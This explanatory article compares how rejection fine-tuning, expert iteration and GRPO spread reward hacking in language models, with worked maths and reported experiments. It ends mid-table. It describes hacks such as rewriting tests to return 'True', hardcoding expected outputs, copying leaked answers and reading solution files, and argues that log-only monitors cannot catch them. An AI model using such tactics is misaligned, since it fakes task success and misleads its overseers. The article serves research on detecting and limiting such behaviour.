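# Reward hacking under filtered self-imitation and online reinforcement learning on the same tasks

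## The two training methods and what a fair comparison needs

Reward hacking occurs when a language model exploits a flaw in its training signal to earn credit for a task without doing it. The problem arises after pretraining, when developers have a model attempt problems, check the attempts automatically and train the model on the results. They can do this in two ways. In filtered self-imitation, they train the model to imitate only the attempts that passed the check. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), they score every attempt, including failures, and adjust the model a little after each batch. Both methods depend on the check, so both can train a model to fool it. It is hard to establish which method does so sooner, and why, partly because "sooner" has several meanings.

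### One task, eight attempts

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding task with a flaw that is easy to see. The model receives two Python files. One sets an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must write an expression that uses each source number exactly once and equals a target. The other holds the test that checks the expression, and the model can edit both files.

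Suppose the numbers are 3, 6 and 7 and the target is 39. An honest solution is 6 × 7 − 3, while a dishonest one rewrites the test so that it returns "True" for any expression. Suppose a developer samples eight attempts, or rollouts, from the same model on this puzzle. Two solve it honestly, one rewrites the test, and five give expressions that equal the wrong number.

The verifier decides whether an output passes. Here it is the test file, including any changes the model made to it, and it passes three of the eight rollouts. The proxy reward is what the verifier awards (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and the true reward records whether the model did the task as intended. For the rollout that rewrote the test, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The true reward is hard to compute in most real coding tasks, so developers train on a proxy. In Countdown-Code, computing it takes one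 line of arithmetic, and Khalifa and colleagues kept it out of training and used it only to count hacks.

The table shows how one round of each method treats the eight rollouts. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used form of online RL. Its "advantage" determines whether training makes each rollout more or less likely, and how strongly.

| Rollouts | Proxy reward | True reward | Filtered self-imitation | Online RL (GRPO) |
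|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest passes | 1 | 1 | Keep and imitate | Push up (advantage +1.29 each) |
| One hack | 1 | 0 | Keep and imitate | Push up (advantage +1.29) |
| Five failures | 0 | 0 | Discard | Push down (advantage −0.77 each) |

Neither method distinguishes the hack from the honest passes, because neither receives any information that would tell them apart. The methods differ in how they treat the five failures.

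### What counts as a hack

A hack is an output that exploits the verifier or the task setup to earn the proxy reward without earning the true reward. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the literature.

Test tampering alters the tests, the grading code or the problem definition. For example, a model might rewrite the test file, or change a problem's target from 39 to 16 and submit 3 + 6 + 7, which equals the new target. Khalifa and colleagues count attacks on the problem separately from attacks on the test. Special-casing leaves the tests unchanged and hardcodes the answers they expect. If the visible tests call a function with the inputs 2 and 5, the program stores the two correct outputs and computes nothing. On ordinary programming benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to flag solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant. Judge exploitation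 takes advantage of flaws in a verifier that is itself a learned model, either a reward model trained on human preferences or a language model acting as judge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as examples long, confident answers that score well without helping more, and rare tokens that raise the score when repeated.

Some exploits fit none of these. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied one set-up in which the prompt contains the correct answer to a maths problem, disguised as a problem ID. A model that copies it answers correctly, so comparing its answer with the key doesn't reveal the copying. To test for copying, they replaced the planted answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer was still correct.

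Reward hacks are harder to count because a model can also earn the reward by luck, through a multiple-choice guess or a buggy program that the tests happen not to catch. Wang and colleagues treat guessing as reward hacking. The formal definition in Countdown-Code (proxy reward 1, true reward 0) ignores how the gap arose, so a rollout that miscopied a source number and passed by accident would count. Where a study's data allow it, lucky and buggy passes should be reported separately, because a model that guesses more often has not learned the same thing as one that edits its tests.

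### Rejection fine-tuning and expert iteration

Rejection fine-tuning is one round of filtered self-imitation. With a pass/fail verifier it runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts and sample several completions for each from the starting model. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more per prompt, commonly at a sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0.
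2. Run the verifier on every completion.
3. Keep those that pass and discard the rest. Where the verifier gives a graded score, the developer may keep the best completion for each prompt, or the best overall.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept completions, often going over them several times; each full pass over the data is an epoch.

The last step uses the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If $K$ is the set of kept prompt–completion pairs $(x, y)$ and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to completion $y$ after prompt $x$, training minimises

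$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in K} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Each kept completion enters the sum once per epoch. In the example, one of the three completions in $K$ is the hack, so a third of what the model learns to imitate on this puzzle is test tampering. The five failures are not in the loss, so they become less likely only to the extent that other outputs become more likely.

Expert iteration repeats the procedure. After step 4, the developer returns to step 1 and samples from the newly trained model, so any behavior the first round made more common appears more often in the second round's samples. The developer can then fine-tune either the latest weights or the original weights on the new data. The names for these methods overlap. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) places STaR (a 2022 loop that trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer) and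 ReST (from 2023) in the same family, and calls the repeated form iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Some papers use "expert iteration" for a single round.

### Online reinforcement learning with GRPO

At each step, online RL updates the model using rollouts the model has just produced. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer training resources. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Instead of using a critic, GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

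1. Take a small batch of prompts and sample a group of $G$ rollouts for each from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on each rollout to get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute the advantage of each rollout: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size.
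5. Throw the rollouts away and start again with the updated model.

In symbols, the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the pass/fail case, in which each $r_i$ is 1 or 0. For the eight rollouts above, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A pass gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29 and a failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The three positive values and five negative values sum to zero, as they always do.

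Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the model genuinely tried the arithmetic, gave up and then rewrote the test, the update reinforces both the arithmetic and the tampering.

How strongly the update reinforces the hack depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group. Had the hack been the only pass among the eight, its advantage would have been about 2.65, twice as large, and each failure's would have been −0.38. Lambert describes this as a trade-off in the formula, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the rollouts get the same reward because it divides by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, the hack's advantage would be 0.875 as the only pass and 0.625 in the original batch.

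When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. This is a second difference from filtered self-imitation. If all eight rollouts pass and one of them is a hack, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, whereas rejection fine-tuning trains on all eight, including the hack.

Most implementations add two restraints. The first, clipping, matters when the developer takes several gradient steps on the same batch. The algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling time. The second is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting model.

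"Online" is also a matter of degree. Lambert notes that large training systems generate samples and update weights in parallel, so the samples usually come from a slightly outdated model. Expert iteration with very short rounds uses samples almost as fresh as those in online RL, though it still learns only from samples that pass.

### Three measures of hacking

Two easily confused fractions describe how much a model hacks. The hack rate is the share of hacks among all samples, and the accepted hack share is the share of hacks among samples that pass the verifier. In the batch of eight, the hack rate is 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent, and the accepted hack share is 1 in 3, or 33 per cent. The accepted hack share equals the hack rate divided by the pass rate.

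The accepted hack share can change during training while the hack rate stays the same. If the same model gets a harder puzzle that it never solves honestly, the hack rate may stay at 1 in 8 while the accepted hack share rises to 100 per cent. If the model instead improves at arithmetic until five of the eight rollouts are honest passes and one is still a hack, the hack rate is still 1 in 8, but the accepted hack share halves to 1 in 6. In filtered self-imitation, the accepted rollouts become the next training set, so the accepted hack share directly affects what the model will imitate. The hack rate measures how often a user would encounter a hack. If a paper reports only one of these measures and omits the pass rate, readers can't work out the other.

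The third measure is onset, the step at which hacking begins. Measuring it requires a threshold, such as the first checkpoint with a hack rate above 5 per cent, and two studies that use different thresholds can report different onsets from identical data. It also requires enough samples. A model that hacks in 1 per cent of rollouts will show no hacks in 37 per cent of batches of 100, so what looks like a sudden start may only be the point at which hacking became common enough to detect.

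### What to match

A matched comparison gives both methods the same starting model, the same prompts, the same verifier and the same number of rollouts.

The starting model determines how often hacks appear before training, and neither method can reinforce a hack it never samples. The prompts determine how difficult the tasks are, and therefore how many honest passes compete with the hacks. Their wording can also discourage tampering or hint at it. Using the same verifier includes using the same output format, time limits, and treatment of rollouts that exceed the length limit. The rollout budget determines how many chances each method has to sample the exploit.

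Beyond these four, the amount of training is hard to match. If both methods draw the same eight rollouts, GRPO trains on all eight once. Rejection fine-tuning might train on only the three that pass, and over four epochs it would process twelve samples. To match GRPO's training tokens it would need 8/3 epochs, assuming equal lengths, and that number changes with the pass rate. The number of optimiser steps (single changes to the weights) also depends on batch size. Chaudhry matched rollouts at 19,200 on a set of easy prompts, but rejection fine-tuning still took 6,920 optimiser steps over 47.2 million tokens, compared with 300 steps over 12.4 million tokens for GRPO. On prompts of mixed difficulty, where fewer samples passed, GRPO processed more tokens than rejection fine-tuning.

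Each method also has its own best learning rate, which developers normally pick by validation score. When the verifier has a loophole, this tuning influences the comparison. Choosing by proxy reward can select the configuration that hacks most, while choosing by true reward favours the one that hacks least.

Distance from the starting model is the last thing that resists matching, since it is an outcome of training and nobody sets it directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Sample outputs from the trained model, ask how much more probable each one is under the trained model than under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model,

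$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big].$$

The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing. If a model hacked one time in eight at the start and training leaves it producing only those same hacks, in the same relative proportions, each hack becomes eight times as probable and the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08. Lambert points out that calling the divergence a "distance" is imprecise, because it lacks the formal properties of one. In this example, swapping the two models makes it infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to the honest solutions that the starting model wrote.

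### Three meanings of "faster"

Suppose two methods both reach a 50% hack rate, method A after 2,000 rollouts and 600 updates, and method B after 5,000 rollouts and 80 updates. A is faster when measured in rollouts, and B is faster when measured in updates. Filtered self-imitation will often look like A because it trains on each kept sample several times.

The number of rollouts is a better basis for comparison than the number of updates. Halving the learning rate may roughly double the number of updates a method needs to change the model by the same amount, without any meaningful difference in training. The number of rollouts at least reflects the compute used to generate them and how many attempts a developer could have inspected during training.

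A method may produce more hacking merely because it has changed the model more in every respect. Measuring how quickly hacking rises per unit of KL divergence from the starting model controls for this. If methods A and B produce models with equal divergence and A's model hacks more, then more of the change A made went towards hacking. Lambert notes that researchers already plot over-optimisation, the point at which a rising proxy score stops bringing real improvement, against KL divergence as well as training steps. A comparison between methods can also use KL divergence, by pairing checkpoints with equal divergence after training, however many steps each took to reach it.

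Few studies allow a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues report figures for both methods on one loophole, but their rejection fine-tuning started from a checkpoint already partly trained with RL. Chaudhry ran a matched experiment, but it used exact integer answers and had no planted loophole. Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments that ran only one method, each with its own model, tasks and definition of a hack.

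## How each method changes the share of hacks in theory

Few studies compare the two methods fairly, so it helps to work out what each should do to the share of hacks under simple assumptions. In a matched comparison, both methods have the same share of hacks among accepted outputs in the first batch, and they can differ only in how training on that batch changes later batches. The figures in this section are calculated from invented inputs unless the text attributes them to an experiment.

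### Filtering with an exact fit

Take a prompt on which the starting model writes an honest pass 20 per cent of the time, a hack 1 per cent of the time and a failure the other 79 per cent. Assume that any given output either always passes or always fails, and that fine-tuning fits the kept samples exactly. With $p$ for the pass rate, here 0.21, the new model's probabilities are

$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p}\ \text{ if } y \text{ passes}, \qquad \pi_1(y) = 0\ \text{ if it fails}.$$

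Every passing output, honest or not, becomes 1/0.21 ≈ 4.76 times as probable. Honest passes rise to 95.2 per cent, hacks rise to 4.8 per cent, and failures disappear. In the next round every output passes, so the model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs and its output probabilities stay the same.

Under these assumptions, one round of filtering raises the hack rate almost fivefold, to 4.8 per cent, which was the accepted hack share in the first batch. Further rounds change neither the hack rate nor the accepted hack share.

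Finite batches also let chance change the hack share. If a round keeps 1,000 samples, the share moves by about 0.7 percentage points (one standard error), and these movements accumulate over repeated rounds in either direction. A hack can even disappear by chance, because eight samples from this prompt contain no hack 92 per cent of the time, and a model that exactly fits a set without hacks will never produce the hack on that prompt again.

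### Filtering when the model learns a strategy

To fit the training data exactly, the model must remember which honest solutions passed. Remembering that 6 × 7 − 3 reaches 39 doesn't help with a new puzzle that has other numbers, whereas a line that makes the test return "True" works on every puzzle. Fine-tuning may therefore teach the model which strategy to use without changing its skill at honest arithmetic.

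Let $h$ be the probability that the model attempts a hack, $a$ the pass rate of hacking attempts and $b$ the pass rate of honest ones. Among the samples that pass, hacks and honest solutions occur in the proportion $ha : (1-h)b$. If the next model chooses its strategy in that proportion, then

$$\frac{h_1}{1-h_1} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of hacking by the ratio of the two pass rates. Suppose the model attempts a hack 1 per cent of the time, hacking attempts pass 95 per cent of the time and honest attempts 30 per cent. The ratio is 3.17, and hacking attempts grow to 3.1 per cent after one round, 9.2 after two, 24.3 after three and 50.4 after four. Two more rounds would take them to 91 per cent. (The hack rate is slightly lower than these figures, because one hacking attempt in twenty fails.)

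The exact-fit example follows the same formula in its first round. Honest attempts make up 99 per cent of the samples and pass 20.2 per cent of the time, while hacks always pass, so the odds of a hack rise by a factor of 4.95, which again gives a share of 4.8 per cent. After that round, both strategies pass every time, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and the share of hacks stops growing. Over several rounds, the share of hacks depends on how quickly the honest pass rate catches up. If that rate climbed from 30 to 50, 70 and 85 per cent over the four rounds, the share of hacks would reach 8.4 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If honest attempts came to pass more often than hacks, the share of hacks would fall.

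Repeated prompts and many epochs bring training closer to an exact fit, because the model can memorise solutions. Fresh prompts in each round favour behaviour that transfers between prompts. Some evidence suggests that a model's honest skill can stay fixed while its strategy shifts. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RL and sorted their outputs by reasoning pattern. The trained models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed. This was clearest on Countdown, the kind of arithmetic puzzle that Countdown-Code builds on. None of the patterns were exploits, though.

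By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL on automatic checks improves a model's existing skills enough to solve problems that were previously out of reach. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so small gains per step make a large difference. If a solution needs ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 95 per cent raises the success rate of the whole solution from 35 to 60 per cent. For a hack that passes 95 per cent of the time, that improvement would cut the ratio of the hack's pass rate to the solution's from 2.7 to 1.6. The figures that assume fixed skill are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, at least for tasks on which the model is still learning.

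### Where a KL penalty leads

Online RL has no single end point, because it depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$. If the model can represent any distribution, the best one is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

A hack and an honest pass earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. With the 20/1/79 prompt and $\alpha$ = 0.5, hacks rise to 3.2 per cent and honest passes to 63.1 per cent, while failures fall to 33.7 per cent. The accepted hack share is still 4.8 per cent.

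This optimum is closely related to the filter. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate what they call a folklore result. If a developer accepts each sample with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the accepted samples follow $\pi^*$ exactly. With rewards of 1 and 0, this means keeping every pass and a fraction $e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the failures. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, so does that fraction, and the procedure becomes the ordinary filter. They study image and molecule generators, but they note that versions of the result were already known for language models.

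They also prove, more generally, that any filter favouring higher rewards amounts to KL-regularised maximisation of a reshaped reward, which equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability that a sample passes the filter. A developer could therefore choose a filter that treats hacks and honest passes differently, even when they earn the same reward and the developer doesn't know which is which. Anil and colleagues consider a filter that removes duplicates, which lowers an output's reshaped reward as that output becomes more common. Suppose eight attempts include three identical test rewrites and two different honest solutions. Removing duplicates cuts the share of hacks among accepted samples from 3 in 5 to 1 in 3. If the honest solutions were identical and the hacks varied, it would raise the share instead.

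An idealised form of GRPO also leaves the ratio of hacks to honest passes unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the exact solution of each GRPO iteration under a KL penalty. The solution multiplies the reference probability of every passing output by one common factor and that of every failing output by another. These factors change between iterations as the pass rate changes, but within each iteration hacks and honest passes are multiplied by the same factor.

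All of this assumes that the model can raise the probability of honest successes without also raising that of honest failures. If it can only choose a strategy, either hacking or an honest attempt, the two earn different average rewards, and the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of hacking by $e^{(a-b)/\alpha}$. With pass rates of 95 per cent for hacks and 30 per cent for honest attempts, and $\alpha$ = 0.1, that factor is about 665, which raises the share of hacking attempts from 1 to 87 per cent. Filtering would need between five and six rounds to produce the same shift. The theoretical case for ratio preservation therefore fails for both methods when the model can only choose a strategy. A penalty tied to the starting model still limits the shift, but expert iteration samples from a new model each round and has no such limit unless the developer adds one. With a learned reward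 model, an exploit can also score higher than any honest answer, which is one source of the over-optimisation curves that researchers have measured for these models.

### The path a policy gradient takes

Many RL runs use a weak KL penalty or none, and they stop long before any optimum. Their results depend on the path. Consider the simplest possible model, which chooses among one honest pass $G$, one hack $H$ and one failure $N$ by a softmax: each has an adjustable score $\theta$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta}$. Plain policy gradient moves each score in proportion to its effect on the pass rate $p = p_G + p_H$. Differentiating gives

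$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_G} = p_G(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_H} = p_H(1-p).$$

The score of the more common output therefore rises faster, although both earn the same reward. The rate of change of $\log(p_H/p_G)$ is $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, so the ratio of hacks to honest passes falls when hacks are the rarer of the two and rises when they are more common.

If a model starts with 20 per cent honest passes and 1 per cent hacks and follows this rule until its pass rate reaches 95 per cent, the share of hacks among accepted samples falls from 4.8 to 0.6 per cent. If the two starting figures are swapped, as they might be on a hard puzzle, the share rises from 95.2 to 99.4 per cent. On a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this shift but not its path.

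Filtered self-imitation has the same tendency at the start of fine-tuning. Its first gradient step on a large sample points in the same direction as the policy gradient, since both raise the average log-probability of the outputs that just passed. After that, filtered self-imitation keeps training on a fixed set in which 4.8 per cent of samples are hacks, so the hacks' share of passing outputs rises back towards that figure as the fit improves. Online RL instead draws a new batch, in which that share is already smaller. Fine-tuning lightly on each filtered set is therefore close to online RL, while fine-tuning to convergence restores the sampled ratio.

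When online RL trains a softmax over two strategies with fixed pass rates, the log-odds of hacking grow at the rate $2h(1-h)(a-b)$. They grow whenever hacking passes more often than the other strategy, but very slowly while $h$ is small. With the earlier pass rates of 95 and 30 per cent, going from 1 to 3 per cent hacks takes about 65 per cent of the training time needed to go from 1 to 50 per cent. Expert iteration takes one round to reach 3 per cent and four to reach 50, because its multiplier does not depend on how rare the hack is. In this toy model, the share of hacks would therefore rise slowly for a long time and then steeply under online RL, while expert iteration would multiply the odds of hacking by the same factor every round. Rounds and gradient steps are different units, so this comparison shows how the shapes of the curves differ, but not which method needs fewer rollouts.

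### What learning from failures adds

It is natural to suppose that online RL treats hacks differently because it also learns from failures. In expectation, and on a single prompt, failures add nothing to the direction of the update. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out the updates for pass/fail rewards. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, multiplies the pass rate by the average gradient over passes, and so ignores failures altogether. GRPO uses

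$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\big(\hat\nabla_{\text{pass}} - \hat\nabla_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the pass rate in the group and each $\hat\nabla$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over that set of rollouts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) reaches the same form for the clipped objective. Because probabilities must sum to one, the gradients over passes and failures cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. With enough samples, pushing failures down is therefore the same as pulling passes up.

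Failures do matter in real groups, which contain perhaps eight rollouts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that subtracting a baseline introduces a learning signal from wrong responses. The update lowers the probability of the specific failures the model just produced. If most of them were honest attempts with arithmetic errors, the update also lowers the probability of whatever those attempts share with honest successes, until other samples correct for it.

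Honest attempts also compare worse with the group average as hacking spreads. In the strategy example, an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.01 when 1 per cent of attempts are hacks. When half are hacks, the group's pass rate has risen to 62.5 per cent and an honest attempt's average advantage has fallen to −0.67, so GRPO trains the model away from honest attempts as a class. Under a filter, the share of honest attempts shrinks only because hacks supply more of the training set.

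### Easy and hard prompts in one batch

The examples so far have each used a single prompt. Across several prompts, the methods can give different results even if neither distinguishes a hack from an honest pass, because they weight prompts differently. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with pass/fail rewards, both rejection sampling and GRPO maximise an increasing function of each prompt's pass rate. All such functions set the same goal on a single prompt, but across several, the function's shape determines how much a gain on a hard prompt counts relative to one on an easy prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies GRPO's function as $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Its slope is 4.6 at a pass rate of 5 per cent and 2.5 at 80 per cent, so a small gain on the harder prompt counts nearly twice as much.

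Suppose a batch has 90 easy prompts and 10 hard ones. The model solves the easy prompts honestly 80 per cent of the time and never hacks them. It never solves the hard prompts honestly but hacks them 5 per cent of the time. With eight samples per prompt, 576 honest solutions and 4 hacks pass the filter on average, so hacks make up 0.7 per cent of the filtered data.

In GRPO, a group with $k$ passes out of eight has a total positive advantage of $\sqrt{k(8-k)}$, which is 2.65 for a single pass, as in the earlier example. Averaged over the probability of each $k$, this total is 2.70 for an easy prompt and 0.94 for a hard one. The sums over all prompts are 242.7 for the easy ones and 9.4 for the hard ones, so hacks receive 3.7 per cent of GRPO's positive weight, more than five times their share of the accepted samples. The hard prompts also supply 3.7 per cent of the negative weight, all of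 it on attempts that failed without hacking.

The gap depends on how the developer filters. Many pipelines keep one passing sample per prompt to stop easy prompts from dominating the data. With this filter, almost every easy prompt in the example yields a sample, as do 3.4 of the 10 hard ones, and the hack share of the filtered data rises to 3.6 per cent. The table also shows a later stage of training, in which the easy prompts pass 99 per cent of the time and everything else is the same.

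| Weighting of the samples | Hacks' share of positive weight, easy prompts at 80% | The same, easy prompts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps every pass | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Filter that keeps one pass per solved prompt | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 3.7% | 34% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 3.2% | 35% |

The final two rows show that dividing by the standard deviation explains little of the difference. Most of it arises because GRPO compares each rollout with its group. As the easy prompts approach a perfect score, their passes earn almost no advantage, while a hack on a hard prompt still earns a large one. The absolute weight on hacks stays at 9.4 while the total weight falls from 252 to 28, so the hacks' share rises. With plain gradient steps, the hacks would spread no faster than before. But optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient,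 so the larger share can make the model learn the hack faster.

The example assumes that hacks occur only where honest work fails. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested a milder form of that assumption. They had five language models play text games with access to a simulated filesystem that contained two planted exploits, a file with the solution and source code with a bug. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, Tower of Hanoi by increasing the number of disks from three to as many as seven, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the board more. For most models and games, hacking became more frequent with each increase in difficulty. In one published trace on two-guess Wordle, the model read the source code, found that the game completes short guesses with letters of the secret word, and then opened the answer file.

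That supports the direction of the example, but not its extremes. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only 10 runs, the models received no training, and a run counted as a hack if the model triggered an exploit, whether or not it won. Roth and colleagues also found that hacking fell as they hid the solution file more deeply, so a hard task with an obscure exploit may produce few hacks. Even a little hacking on easy prompts narrows the gap between the methods. If the model in the example also hacked in 0.5 per cent of attempts at easy prompts, hacks would make up 1.3 per cent of the filtered data and 4.4 per cent of GRPO's positive weight. GRPO's share would then be about three times as large, instead of five.

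### When hacks grow under a fixed verifier

The softmax examples give every output its own score, but a neural network shares its weights across all outputs, so a training step that makes honest solutions more likely can also make hacks more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the effect of shared weights in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or online RL on automatic checks). They assume a fixed set of prompts, a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct response, and training that follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in infinitely small steps. They count every accepted wrong answer as a hack, including lucky and buggy passes.

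Write $q$ for the accepted hack share, so that the rate of correct responses is $p_G = p(1-q)$. Training under these assumptions never lowers $p$, but correctness depends on both factors. Moya and colleagues show that it falls exactly when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. A rising hack share is therefore compatible with improving performance for a while.

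Their main result says when $q$ rises. For each of the three groups (correct responses $G$, hacks $H$ and rejected responses $N$), let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the group, which is the direction in weight space that makes it more likely fastest. The accepted hack share grows if and only if

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

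Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over failures also favours hacks over correct responses. The other term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the hacks' share of the passes, because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to that share. In the three-output softmax, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the condition reduces to $q > 1/2$, which is the rule that the more common output gains.

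They checked the result in a small artificial decision problem with eight prompts, where they could compute every gradient exactly. At the start the leakage was −1 and the hack bias was $4q$, so the threshold was a hack share of one quarter. When the hack share started at 10 per cent, correctness and the pass rate both rose throughout. When it started at 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent correctness fell from the beginning. They also fixed the starting pass rate and a starting hack share of 30 per cent, and found that changing only the features of the rejected responses determined whether correctness began to fall early, late or not at all during the run. Rejected responses can therefore affect hacking even when the update is exact, through the features they have in common with correct responses and hacks.

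A monitor that reads only the training logs cannot tell whether the accepted responses include hacks. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The rewards are identical, so the samples, updates and logs are identical too. Moya and colleagues extend the argument to corrections by swapping the labels of correct responses and hacks. They show that no rule based only on the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. A monitor with other knowledge of the task may still succeed. The argument also covers filtered self-imitation, because it requires only that the training procedure use no information beyond the verifier's verdicts.

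It covers KL penalties for the same reason. A penalty limits how far the hack rate can move from the reference model's, but the guaranteed bound is loose. For a model that starts at the reference with a pass rate of 21 per cent, and with rewards that never exceed 1, the bound keeps the hack rate within 10 percentage points of the reference model's only if the penalty weight is about 40. A penalty that large would let the model learn very little.

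Moya and colleagues then tested GRPO itself on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but an error in the other digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint without solving the task. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct solutions, 30 per cent copied hints and 40 per cent wrong answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 rollouts, with no KL penalty.

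Over those 320 rollouts, the average acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The share of hacks among accepted responses rose from 56.2 to 97.8 per cent. All these changes went in the same direction for each of the five random seeds. The outcome was nearly the same for a starting mixture with fewer wrong answers, where the hack share rose from 61.2 to 99.5 per cent. When Moya and colleagues added a correction based on audits of a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 labels per run, correctness with the first mixture reached 95.2 per cent.

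GRPO did not preserve the ratio of hacks to other accepted responses on this task, since the odds of a hack among accepted responses rose about 35-fold. The rise fits both alternatives, because hacks were already the more common kind of pass and copying a hint is probably more reliable than working out six replacements. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because the hack share was above half in both starting mixtures. It also didn't test filtered self-imitation. An exact filter on the same starting model would have left the accepted hack share near 56 per cent, while a filter that taught only the choice between copying and calculating would have raised it every round.

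## Comparisons from the same starting model with a known loophole

In theory, the outcome depends on whether fine-tuning teaches a model particular solutions or a general strategy, which only experiments can settle. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only the gradient-fingerprint study by Wang and colleagues with figures for both methods from the same starting model on the same loophole. They wanted to show that their hack detector could clean up a training set, and they included ordinary rejection fine-tuning and continued RL as baselines, not to compare the two methods with each other.

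### One checkpoint, two continuations

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. Both loopholes came from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by a different Wang. Its maths prompts disguise the answer as a problem ID. Its coding prompts contain a complete correct solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit to cheating if the model does.

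Wang and colleagues trained the model with RL on these prompts and stopped at step 10 in maths and step 20 in code, before the model relied almost entirely on the leak. From that checkpoint, they ran one round of rejection fine-tuning, sampling across the whole training set and training for five epochs on a random subset of the samples that passed. For comparison, they continued RL from the same checkpoint with the leaks in place.

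Loophole accuracy is the share of test problems that the model gets right when the prompt leaks the correct answer. True accuracy is the share it still gets right when the planted answer is wrong. The test sets held 440 maths problems and 271 coding problems, all of which a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had solved at least once in four attempts. The table gives percentages, with changes from the starting checkpoint in brackets.

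| Training after the checkpoint | Maths, loophole accuracy | Maths, true accuracy | Code, loophole accuracy | Code, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 42.0 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 19.6 |
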